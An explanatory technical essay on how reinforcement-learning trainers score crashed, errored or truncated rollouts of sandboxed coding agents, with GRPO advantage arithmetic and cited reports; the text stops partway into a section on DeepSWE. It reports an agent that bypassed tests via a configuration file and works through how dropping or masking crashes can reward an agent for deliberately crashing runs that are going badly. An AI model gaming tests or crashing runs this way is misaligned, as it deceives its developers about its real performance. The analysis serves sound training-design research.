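# Whether crashed or errored agent rollouts are discarded or scored as failures

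## How agents are trained in sandboxes and how a run can fail

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes its next command based on that output. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the model's weights are updated to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

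An agent's attempt at a software task can last many minutes, and the machine it runs on sometimes fails. If a container crashes, a command hangs, or the program that runs the tests stops responding, the attempt has no reliable reward. Developers may repeat the attempt, leave it out of the training update, or count it as a failure. This choice affects what the agent learns, and it matters for the claim in AI safety that this kind of training could teach agents to avoid being stopped.

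### One repair task, from issue to reward

A *rollout*, or run, is one attempt by the agent at a task during training, from prompt to final state. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a run proceeds when Amazon trains coding agents, and runs in other developers' set-ups proceed in much the same way.

Each task comes with an issue (a bug report for a software project), the project's repository at a fixed commit, a container image with the software the project needs, and a set of tests. The system uses the image to start a *sandbox*, an isolated container in which the agent's commands run. Most of Amazon's sandboxes had two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory. The model runs elsewhere, on GPUs, behind an inference server, which takes the text of the run so far and returns the model's next tokens.

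The model and the sandbox then take turns. The model might begin by searching the repository for a function that the issue mentions, and the sandbox runs the search and returns the matching lines as text. The model opens a file, edits it, runs a test, gets an error, and edits again. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent ordinary shell commands, an editing command that replaces a range of lines, and a submit command that ends the run. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, gave theirs a single tool for executing shell commands and report runs of tens to hundreds of calls. Files and background processes persist between calls, so a half-finished installation at call five is still there at call fifty. In traces from two of Amazon's training campaigns, sandboxes spent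 74–91% of their lifetime idle, waiting for the model.

When the agent stops, the trainer (the software that runs the loop) extracts a patch, which is the difference between the agent's files and the original commit. It starts a separate grading sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the official tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail or the patch does not apply. Amazon's trainer now also removes test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Chang and colleagues instead run the tests in the sandbox where the agent worked.

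Suppose that midway through such a run, the agent starts the project's test suite to check an edit, and the test process tries to use more memory than the sandbox has. The operating system then kills a process. The edit may have made the program allocate memory without end, or the suite may need 10 GiB regardless of the edit when the sandbox has only 8 GiB. Both may also have contributed, if the suite was already close to the limit and the edit was a little wasteful. This kind of failure complicates nearly every point below.

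### From eight rewards to one update

A single reward carries little information, since a 1 on an easy task is what anyone would expect. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the systems in this section use, deals with this by comparison. It samples a *group* of runs for the same task, eight in Amazon's training and ten in that of Golubev and colleagues, and takes their mean reward as the *baseline*, the expected reward that it subtracts from each run. What remains is the run's *advantage*:

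$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of run $i$ and $G$ the size of the group. Leaving aside some safeguards against large steps, the update moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token that the model wrote in run $i$, $h_{i,t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. A positive advantage makes every token the model wrote in that run more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. Text that came from the tools does not count, because the model did not write it.

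If two runs of eight pass, the baseline is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing at that step. One advantage applies to the whole run, so if a crash counts as 0, a run with thirty sensible commands before a crash gets the same −0.25 in the first example as a run with thirty useless ones. Because the runs share a baseline, wrongly scoring one as 0 also changes the advantages of the other seven.

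Many recipes, including those of Golubev and colleagues and of Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Explore More, Drift Less*, also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This increases the advantage of a rare success. A lone success among eight has an advantage of 0.875 without the division and about 2.65 with it. Chang and colleagues left the division out when they trained a web-search agent whose answers were graded by another language model, which sometimes gave the same answer different grades. With the division, a lone success among sixteen has an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of a point.

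Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method, takes its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward a run will receive. The advantage is how far the actual reward is above or below that prediction, so PPO does not need a group.

### The ways a run can end

Chang and colleagues' software records a typed reason for why each run ended, so the trainer can distinguish a finished task from an exhausted budget or an execution error. The list below is slightly more detailed than theirs. A valid result here means a verdict on the work the agent actually did.

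| What happens | Does a valid result exist? | Could the agent have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | Yes | Yes, by choice |
| The run reaches a token or step limit | It can: the tests can run on whatever the agent left | Yes, by looping or working slowly |
| The run reaches a wall-clock limit | It can, as above | In part; slow machines use up the same clock |
| One command times out and the agent gets an error as text | Not yet; the run goes on | Often |
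| The sandbox dies | No, unless the trainer saved a copy | Sometimes |
| The inference server fails | No, unless the trainer can resume the run | Hardly ever |
| The grader fails or times out | No, though the patch may survive | Sometimes |

The second and third are *truncations*, in which a limit ends the run before the agent submits. The last three are *infrastructure failures*, in which errors in the systems around the model leave a run without a valid result.

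Truncation leaves the sandbox intact, and the work in it may be good. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, reports that when trials ran out of time but were still graded as the agent left them, 11.8% passed. These trials were part of an evaluation, but a trainer could also grade truncated runs.

An agent controls how many steps it takes, but a time limit also counts delays outside its control, such as a queue at the inference server or slow compilation on a crowded machine. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an open recipe for training terminal agents, set no cap on turns, only time limits of 1,800 seconds for the agent and 120 for the grader. The same sequence of commands could therefore finish on a quiet cluster and time out on a busy one. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents inside existing agent software on remote sandboxes, lists execution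 timeouts among the failures that are unrelated to the model. That seems too generous, since an agent can start a program that never finishes.

A timeout on a single command does not end the run. The tool layer stops waiting and returns an error, and the agent can try something else. Yan and colleagues reproduced one such timeout with a multi-line block of shell input that lacked its closing marker. Their old code waited 300 seconds for the rest of the input, while a later version checks the syntax first and rejects the command in about four milliseconds. The agent makes the same mistake in both versions, but the old code also uses up five minutes of any time limit on the run. A command may have partly run before it timed out, so Yan and colleagues send each command only once, and Chang and colleagues retry only when they can show that execution never began. Child processes that survive the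 timeout can also block the sandbox, which ends a run that could otherwise have recovered.

When a sandbox crashes or is shut down, the agent's files are lost, including any patch that the trainer has not yet extracted. Often the agent did not cause the failure. For example, sandboxes can be lost when an administrator updates the machines they run on. But Yan and colleagues also reproduced a case in which a command that printed endless output filled the 2 GiB memory limit in under ten seconds and killed the small program that relays commands into the sandbox. After they capped how much output that program keeps, the same command ran until its normal timeout. The same agent behaviour therefore caused an infrastructure failure before the change and an ordinary error after it.

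Inference-server failures are fairly common. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model, failures and timeouts of the generation engine made up more than half of the software failures during reinforcement learning. In *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from such faults, Zhou, Hu and colleagues measured the delay in one set-up. It took about 30 seconds to notice that a server had failed and 38.5 seconds to rebuild it, plus the time to regenerate the interrupted text. If the trainer has kept the tokens generated so far and the sandbox is still up, the run can continue from where generation stopped.

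Grader failures are easier to repair when the trainer has the patch, because it can grade the patch again. In Chang and colleagues' design, the tests run in the agent's own sandbox, so if the sandbox dies during grading, the evidence needed to grade the run may be lost. Yan and colleagues found test runs that stopped at a default limit of 300 seconds because a setting was missing. At the intended 1,800 seconds, the known-correct patches passed again. From outside, such a timeout looks the same as one caused by a patch that sends the tests into an endless loop, which would be the agent's fault.

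A list of the ways a run can end misses some failures, because the affected run ends normally and receives a score of 1 or 0 like any other. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) records that, early in reinforcement learning for a coding model, sandbox start-up set environment variables that caused some graders to give wrong verdicts. In the worst cases, a single sandbox fault blanked the output of roughly the next forty steps.

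### Exogenous and behaviour-caused failure

The column on whether the agent could have caused the ending is based on the distinction between exogenous and behaviour-caused failures. A failure is *exogenous* if its probability does not depend on what the agent does, and *behaviour-caused* if the agent's actions make it more or less likely. A failure can be behaviour-caused even if the agent did nothing wrong. For example, an agent might exhaust the memory by installing a large package for good reasons.

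Strictly exogenous failures are rarer than they look, because of run length. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into a training workload with a probability of 0.5%, and since each run has many steps, about 9% of runs were hit. If each step carries an independent risk $q$, a run of $n$ steps meets at least one fault with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the chance of a fault at each step, $q$, is 0.5%, the chance of at least one fault is about 9% in a 19-step run and 39% in a 100-step run. The agent's actions don't cause these faults, but an agent that takes fewer steps encounters fewer of them. Most mid-run failures that people call random are therefore independent of the agent's behavior at each step, but only roughly independent of it over a whole run. When a sandbox fails to start, the failure is fully independent of the agent's behavior because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

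Running out of memory can fall under three different rows of the table, depending on where it happens and what the system kills. If the system kills only the test process, the agent gets an error message and carries on. If it kills the whole container, the run loses its sandbox. If memory runs out later, in the grading sandbox, the grader has failed, and a trainer who doesn't notice may record that as failed tests.

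Sometimes a run clearly fails because the sandbox's memory limit is too low. When Yan and colleagues graded known-correct patches for a large set of repair tasks, 22 tasks from Modin, a Python library for handling large tables of data, ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. An agent that submitted the correct fix for one of those tasks could not have earned a 1 in the 8 GiB sandbox.

Other cases are mixed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes one, again from evaluation, in which models had to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models began by installing the usual Python data-science packages and, under tight limits, ran out of memory during the installation, before writing any solution code. Others implemented the mathematics using only the standard library and never came near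 the limit. The first approach works on a machine with more memory, so whether it is an error depends on the memory limit the developer chose.

A container system can guarantee a container some memory and separately set a hard limit at which it kills the container. If the two are equal, as they were in Anthropic's original set-up, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. But Anthropic also found that most of the tasks that crashed under its strictest limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution. Scoring those runs as zero would have been roughly right, even though the zero would have been given for the crash rather than for an incorrect solution.

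A failure caused entirely by the machine can still change what the agent does next. In one run, Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error unrelated to the task. The model received the error as ordinary command output, treated it as a memory problem in the code, and left the real bug untouched in its next action. A developer reading the log would see the agent looking for the bug in the wrong place.

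A trainer may therefore have to decide what reward, if any, to give a run that stopped because memory ran out, even when the log does not establish why it ran out. The trainer may also still need to compute a baseline for seven other runs of the same task.

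## What each treatment of a failed run does to the gradient

Suppose a trainer samples eight runs of one repair task. Three pass the tests, and three submit patches that fail them. In the other two, the sandbox crashes before the agent submits, so there is no valid result. Most ways of handling those two runs also change the update from the other six, because the runs share a baseline.

### Definitions

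*Retrying*, or resampling, means running the task again from the start until a valid result replaces the crashed run. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, retries at every stage from sandbox creation to grading. When Orchard attributes a sandbox crash to exhausted resources, it gives the next attempt more CPU and memory. Some trainers also resample runs that failed because of the agent's own actions. *EmbodyAgent* (2026), which trains vision-language models to act in a simulator by writing Python, rejects failed runs whose context exceeds a million tokens. It draws up to three replacements per group and computes the advantages over the final group.

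A trainer can *resume* a crashed run instead of starting another if it has saved more than the text. In the Belayer system of Zhou and colleagues, a saved point is ready for recovery only once the trainer has captured the sandbox's files and running state and tied both to the same step in the log. Otherwise, the model could continue from a log that records edits missing from the restored files.

*Dropping* removes crashed runs before the trainer computes the baseline, so they affect neither the baseline nor the gradient. *ClawGym II* drops runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as HTTP errors and failed start-ups. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) drops every run that an infrastructure failure leaves without a verdict.

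*Masking* keeps crashed runs in the baseline, usually with a reward of 0, and then gives them no weight in the loss. It differs from dropping only in the order of operations, which is easy to miss in code because a crashed run ends with an advantage of zero either way. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares dropping (which it calls Adv-Mask-Before) with masking (Adv-Mask-After) on mathematical answers that ran past a length limit.

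The trainer can also *discard the whole group*. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and other agent tasks, describes a trainer that records why each run failed and drops those lost to an environment crash. If more than half of the group is still valid, the trainer repeats some of the valid runs to fill the gaps. Otherwise it discards the group. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a finer-grained scheme for agents whose runs contain several dialogues. A run with no valid dialogue left gets zero advantage, and the trainer rejects the group only when no run in it survives. The scheme's rules catch infrastructure failures but also some of the model's own errors, such as repetition and calls to unavailable tools.

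*Scoring as failure* gives a crashed run the same reward as an unsuccessful attempt, here 0, and *scoring below failure* gives it less, for example −1. A trainer can score crashes below failure by accident. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial code such as chip designs, marks runs that the grader could not judge with −1 and warns that treating this marker as an ordinary reward would create a spurious negative gradient. Its trainer retries after any of a fixed list of system failures and excludes runs that the grader still cannot judge from both the group statistics and the loss.

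If there is a critic, the trainer can also *continue from its estimate* by filling in the missing reward with the critic's prediction at the point where the run stopped.

### Three passes, three failures and two crashes

For the group of eight, the treatments that need no new runs give these advantages:

| Treatment of the two crashes | Baseline | Each pass | Each failure | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
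| Score as 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Drop | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | absent |
| Mask after the baseline | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Score as −1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 |
| Discard the group | none | absent | absent | absent |

Scoring the crashes as 0 gives them the same advantage as patches that failed the tests. Dropping them penalizes the failed patches more, with an advantage of −0.5, because half of the remaining runs passed. Retrying the crashed runs has about the same effect as dropping them. If one of the two replacements passes and the other fails, the baseline is again 0.5, but eight runs contribute to the update instead of six.

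With masking, the advantages no longer sum to zero. The three passes add up to +1.875 and the three failures to −1.125, so the six kept runs average +0.125. This bias makes completed runs as a whole slightly more likely, whether or not they passed, so it at least favours finishing. The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects to this in DAPO, a widely copied recipe that masks overlong answers after computing the advantages, because the excluded runs still count towards the baseline even though the trainer otherwise ignores them.

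With crashes at −1, an ordinary failure has an advantage of only −0.125, a third of what it was before. In a worse group, with one pass, four failures and three crashes, the baseline is −0.25 and each failed patch has an advantage of +0.25. The update then makes wrong patches more likely, because they score above the group's average. *EmbodyAgent* also scores some runs below an ordinary failure. It ends an episode after four pieces of code have stopped with runtime errors, and it subtracts a penalty for each error.

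Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the signs of the advantages, but it rescales them by a factor that depends on how crashes are treated. The standard deviation is 0.48 when crashes score 0 and 0.78 when they score −1, so after the division, the harsher score lowers the advantage of a pass from 1.29 to 1.12.

The repeated runs in *GLM-5* add some noise of their own. The example group needs two copies to get back to eight runs, and these copies contain no new information. If both are passes, the baseline is 0.625 and each pass has an advantage of +0.375. If both are failures, the baseline is 0.375 and each pass has an advantage of +0.625.

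Discarding whole groups adds no wrong reward, but it changes which tasks the model trains on. Suppose 9% of runs crash, independently of one another. A trainer that discarded every group of eight containing a crash would discard 53% of its groups, while the *GLM-5* rule would discard about 0.3%. But on a task where half of the runs crash, even the *GLM-5* rule would discard 64% of the groups, so the tasks that crash most would largely disappear from training.

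### Groups in which every run fails, or every run passes

Now suppose that six runs fail the tests and two crash. If the crashes count as 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group gives no gradient. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes this general problem of pass-or-fail rewards. Dropping or masking the crashes gives no gradient either. Only a score below failure separates the crashes from the runs that failed the tests. If a crash scores −1, the baseline is −0.25, each crash has an advantage of −0.75, and each of the other six runs has an advantage of +0.25.

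Scoring a crash as failure therefore deters crashing only on tasks where some run succeeds, and the deterrent grows with the success rate. If each of the other seven runs passes with probability $s$, a crashed run in a group of eight has an expected advantage of $-7s/8$. That is −0.79 on a task with a 90% success rate but only −0.04 on one with 5%, so crashes are barely penalized early in training on hard tasks.

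Dropping crashed runs removes the training signal when all the remaining runs pass. In a group with six passes and two crashes, scoring the crashes as 0 gives each pass +0.25 and each crash −0.75, which strongly discourages crashing on a task the agent can clearly solve. If the trainer drops the crashes, only passes remain and the gradient is zero. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* keeps only groups that contain both a success and a failure among the valid runs, so its trainer would discard this group. Masking falls between the two, giving each pass +0.25 and each crash nothing.

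### What dropping and masking optimise

The arithmetic so far concerns single groups. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives the average effects of dropping and masking. Its derivation is for runs cut off by a length limit, but the algebra does not depend on why a run has no result.

Fix one task. Let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent produces run $\tau$, let $R$ be the run's reward, and let $C$ be the event that the run completes with a valid result. Two averages matter:

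$$V_{\text{filt}} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C], \qquad V_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

$V_{\text{filt}}$ is the average reward of completed runs, and $V_{\text{full}}$ is the average over all runs, with crashes counted as 0. For the example group, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.375.

Normally the choice of baseline makes no difference to the expected update. The probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ averages to zero over them, and a constant times zero is zero. A trainer that averages over completed runs only loses this protection, because

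$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid C] = \nabla_\theta \log P(C)$$

and the right-hand side is not zero when the agent's behaviour affects its chance of completing. *FC-SWE* (2026) runs into a related difficulty. It trains software agents on recovery attempts that exist only because an earlier attempt failed, and compares these with the earlier attempts in one group. Since the comparison set depends on outcomes, the paper concedes that its update does not inherit the usual guarantee of being unbiased.

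The average reward of completed runs is a quotient, the sum of $\pi_\theta(\tau)R$ over completed runs divided by $P(C)$. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid C] - V_{\text{filt}}\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$$

and substituting the previous identity for $\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$ turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_{\text{filt}})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid C\big] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

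The left side is the expected update when failed runs are dropped. The right side is the direction that most increases reward *conditional on completion*. Dropping failed runs therefore trains the agent to do well in the runs that complete, but the objective doesn't include how often runs complete.

Masking puts $V_{\text{full}}$ in place of $V_{\text{filt}}$, which leaves an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_{\text{full}})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid C\big] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_{\text{filt}} - V_{\text{full}})\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$$

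The new term makes completion more likely whenever completed runs have a higher average reward than all runs together. In the example, its coefficient is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, which is the leftover average from the table. Each kept run's advantage is therefore 0.125 higher than it would be if failed runs were dropped.

How strong is that push compared with simply scoring crashes as 0? *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* observes that when incomplete runs earn 0, expected reward on a task is the probability of completing times the average reward of completed runs. Write $p$ for $P(C)$. Then $V_{\text{full}} = pV_{\text{filt}}$, and a few lines of algebra, which neither paper sets out in this form, put the three expected updates on one scale:

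$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{drop:}\quad & p\,\nabla_\theta V_{\text{filt}} \\
\text{mask:}\quad & p\,\big[\nabla_\theta V_{\text{filt}} + (1-p)V_{\text{filt}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p\big] \\
\text{score as 0:}\quad & p\,\big[\nabla_\theta V_{\text{filt}} + V_{\text{filt}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

If a quarter of runs crash and half of the completed runs pass, the coefficient on completion is 0 under dropping, 0.125 under masking and 0.5 under scoring as 0. If only 2% of runs crash, the coefficients are 0, 0.01 and 0.5. Masking's coefficient is the scoring-as-0 coefficient multiplied by the crash rate, so the pressure it puts on the model to complete runs weakens as crashes become rarer. kalomaze calls masking "the absence of pressure", which is true of dropping and nearly true of masking when failures are rare. Skywork's experiment on truncated answers fits this order, with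 truncation rising steadily under dropping and masking's result lying between those of dropping and no exclusion. In *EasyPPO*'s training runs, the analogue of dropping drove truncation towards 100%.

When failures are rare, the choice has little effect on any single update. *EasyPPO* bounds the gap between the filtered and unfiltered gradients by $2\Gamma(1-p)$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest contribution a single run can make. The bound covers only one step, so the failure rate can still climb over thousands of steps when nothing in the objective discourages failures.

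### When the failure is not the agent's doing

If a crash is fully exogenous, $p$ does not depend on the model's weights, so $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is zero and all three updates point in the same direction. Scoring such crashes as 0 makes training noisier and slower but does not change its direction on average. *iCoder-27B* warns of a spurious negative gradient, and any single update can indeed make a good run less likely because it crashed. This effect cancels out over many groups if crashes are equally likely in good and bad runs. With a group size of eight and a few hundred updates, the noise may still be reason enough to exclude crashed runs.

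Crashes that are equally likely at every step are a harder case, because longer runs are more likely to crash. Suppose an agent can solve a task by a quick method that takes 19 steps and succeeds 40% of the time on a reliable machine, or by a careful method that takes 100 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. With a fault rate of 0.5% per step, 91% of the quick runs and 61% of the careful ones finish without crashing. If crashes count as 0, both methods average a reward of about 0.36, so the agent has no reason to prefer the careful one. If the trainer drops the crashed runs, the careful method averages 0.6 and the quick one 0.4. Dropping them is therefore the right choice here if the agent will later work on reliable machines.

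Retrying has the same objective as dropping in all these cases. A trainer that reruns a task until it gets a valid result is sampling from completed runs, so its average is again conditional on completion. Orchard's retries differ slightly because they get more memory, so a wasteful approach that would crash at the normal limit can pass and earn a full reward. Resuming the interrupted run avoids conditioning on completion, because the trainer gets the reward that run would have earned without the interruption. If the agent's own process filled the memory, though, the restored sandbox may well run out again.

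*EmbodyAgent* replaces a run with more than a million tokens of context only if the run failed. Until the three replacements are used up, it discards these failures but still counts the successes, which makes very long runs look better than they are.

### How exclusion can favour selective crashing

Dropping crashed runs leaves the gradient with no term that rewards completion. It also gives the agent a reason to seek crashes if the agent can tell partway through that a run is going badly. The example below is an original calculation on an invented task and does not come from *EasyPPO*.

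Suppose the bug in a repair task is equally likely to be in a short Python file or deep inside a compiled library, and the agent finds out which only after some searching. It succeeds 90% of the time when the bug is in the Python file and 10% of the time when it is in the library, so an agent that always finishes earns 0.5 on average. Let $c$ be the fraction of library cases in which the agent crashes the sandbox, for example by starting a build that doesn't fit in memory.

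| Fraction of library cases that crash | Reward conditional on completion | True reward, crashes as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

An agent that always crashes on the library bugs raises its conditional reward from 0.5 to 0.9, while the share of tasks it actually solves falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Dropping crashed runs and retrying them both optimise conditional reward, but retrying also requires the trainer to run replacements until one has its bug in the Python file.

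Masking does not fix this, even though its extra term favours completion. The baseline is the average over all runs, between 0.45 and 0.5. A run that finishes a library case earns 0.1 on average, so its expected advantage is near −0.4, while a run that crashes there contributes 0. The update therefore makes finishing less likely and shifts some of that probability to crashing. The extra term is zero when nothing crashes. It grows as crashes become more common, but in this example it never grows enough to reverse the direction of the update.

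The example is extreme, but the same incentive exists in ordinary runs. Suppose that finishing from a given point in a run would succeed with probability $q$. Finishing is then better than crashing by $q - V_{\text{filt}}$ under dropping, $q - V_{\text{full}}$ under masking, $q$ if a crash counts as 0, and $q + 1$ if it counts as −1. Under dropping or masking, crashing is better than finishing whenever $q$ is below the baseline, which will be true of a good share of runs on almost any task. If crashes count as 0, finishing is better even when the chance of success is small.

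For this to have a real effect, the agent must be able to tell that a run is going badly and to take an action, such as crashing the sandbox, that the trainer will classify as an infrastructure failure. It must also already take that action sometimes, because the gradient towards crashing is proportional to how often crashes occur at that point. And when an update makes one way of finishing less likely, most of the freed probability may go to other ways of finishing rather than to crashing.

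### Assumptions, and where the result fails

*EasyPPO*'s derivation is for on-policy training, in which the current model generates every run. It leaves out PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, so it describes the first small step away from the model that generated the runs. *GLM-5*'s training meets neither condition. Its runs can span several versions of the model, and it removes tokens whose probability has changed too much since generation. It also discards any run whose oldest tokens come from a version too far behind the current one. This is another kind of dropping, and the agent's behaviour affects it because slow runs are more likely to become too old.

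The formulas also use exact averages, whereas GRPO estimates them from a few runs. Each run is compared with a group mean that includes it. When the trainer scores or masks crashes, this multiplies the expected update by 7/8 in a group of eight but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also weights tasks differently according to how mixed their results are, so the update is no longer the exact gradient of conditional reward.

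The most important assumption is that the whole run counts as one action with one baseline. This fits GRPO well, because it gives every token in a run the same advantage. PPO's critic gives each token its own baseline, based on everything so far in the run, and *EasyPPO* says the identity between dropping and conditional reward need not hold for PPO. A critic trained only on completed runs learns $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, C]$, the average reward of completed continuations from the current state $s_t$.

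This matters considerably in the two-branch task. Once the agent has found that the bug is in the library, an accurate critic trained on completed runs predicts 0.1. Finishing earns 0.1 on average, so its expected advantage is 0 and the token-level update no longer pulls the agent towards crashing, even though crashing would still raise the conditional reward. A critic trained on all runs, with crashes scored as 0, predicts $0.1(1-c)$ at the same point. Finishing then has an expected advantage of $0.1c$, which slightly favours it. *EasyPPO* recommends this combination for truncated runs, excluding failed runs from the policy's loss but not from the critic's. Both results require a critic that can distinguish the hopeless cases. If it predicts about 0.5 for every run, the result is the same as with GRPO.

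### Continuing from the critic's estimate

A critic also allows a trainer to keep an interrupted run without inventing a final reward for it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed how to do this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* for simulated control tasks, where trainers routinely stop an episode after a fixed number of steps.

They argue that the right treatment depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, there is no reward after the deadline, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. They illustrate this with a two-state game. The agent can wait in the first state without penalty or jump to the second for a reward of 1, after which it receives a penalty of 1 at every step until time runs out. The best strategy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best by never jumping.

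If the limit exists only for the trainer's convenience, the episode would have gone on and so would its rewards. Here Pardo and colleagues have the critic learn from the target

$$
y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}
$$

where $r$ is the reward of the last step, $s'$ the state in which it left the agent, $V$ the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping. In a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 and episodes of only three moves, it taught the agent always to head for the more valuable goal. An agent that treated the cut-off as a real ending went for the nearer one. With PPO, a simulated one-legged robot that had trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

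Pardo and colleagues add that the method is valid for any early ending that the environment did not cause, which would cover a crashed container. *T2SPO* (2026) applies the same rule in a version of PPO for language-model agents, where the advantage estimate uses a value of zero after a true ending and the critic's estimate after a truncation. A truncated run leaves a last state for the critic to evaluate, but a sandbox that crashes in the middle of a command may return no output, and the trainer then has to use the state before that command.

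Suppose the critic predicted 0.4 when a run began and 0.7 just before the machine failed. Without discounting, using that last prediction in place of the missing reward gives the actions at the start an advantage of +0.3. Scoring the crash as 0 would have given them −0.4, and dropping the run would have left them out of the gradient. In the two-branch task, a crash in a library case would be scored at the critic's prediction of 0.1, which is also the average score for finishing, so the agent would gain nothing by crashing there.

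The agent would also lose nothing if its own last command filled the memory. The estimate of 0.7 from just before that command would still give the run credit for a success that the command has made impossible. Continuing from the estimate therefore suits failures that the agent did not cause, and it needs a critic whose predictions are reliable at the states where runs tend to break off. GRPO has no critic, so its users have to choose among the other treatments.

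## Runs stopped by a length, step or time limit

Unlike many crashed runs, a truncated run usually ends partly because of the agent's behaviour, such as looping, reasoning at great length or repeatedly testing the same patch. Excluding the run may therefore leave behaviour unpenalised that the developer wants to discourage, or it may avoid penalising a sound attempt that only needed a higher limit. Most of the published arguments and experiments on excluding runs concern truncation.

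### Masking long answers in DAPO

The best-known rule for excluding truncated runs comes from *DAPO* (2025), in which researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics problems. Each run was a single written answer, with no tool use. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and any other answer −1, and the trainer penalised truncated answers by default. The researchers argued that this could penalise sound reasoning just for being long, and so mislead the model about whether the reasoning was valid. They called this effect reward noise.

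The DAPO paper first tries overlong filtering, which gives truncated answers no weight in the loss. It reports that filtering made training much more stable and raised accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition used as a test set. Adding only filtering to plain GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 points. Each score averages 32 passes over the test problems, which reduces the randomness of testing but doesn't show how much results would differ between training runs.

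Their second remedy keeps the penalty and makes it gradual. The trainer adds a length term to the reward for correctness, and with the paper's settings an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens receives

$$
R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}
$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and a correct answer that finishes exactly at the limit earns 0. Even at the limit, a correct answer scores higher than a short wrong answer, which earns −1.

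Filtering removes the penalty for truncation, while the graded term adds to that penalty and starts it earlier. Yet kalomaze quotes the documentation of verl, the training library on which the researchers built DAPO, as saying that most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it somehow overlapped with the graded penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which includes filtering as one of the steps toward the final 50 points. The six-point gain is evidence that filtering can beat a flat penalty for truncation, but weak evidence that it adds anything once a graded penalty is in place.

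### DeepSWE and its two timeouts

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the rule from written answers to agents. Together AI and the Agentica project used only reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to repair software. The training used about 4,500 tasks and took six days on 64 GPUs. The agent could run shell commands, search the code, edit files and declare itself finished. Its first-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, rose from 23% to 42.2%.

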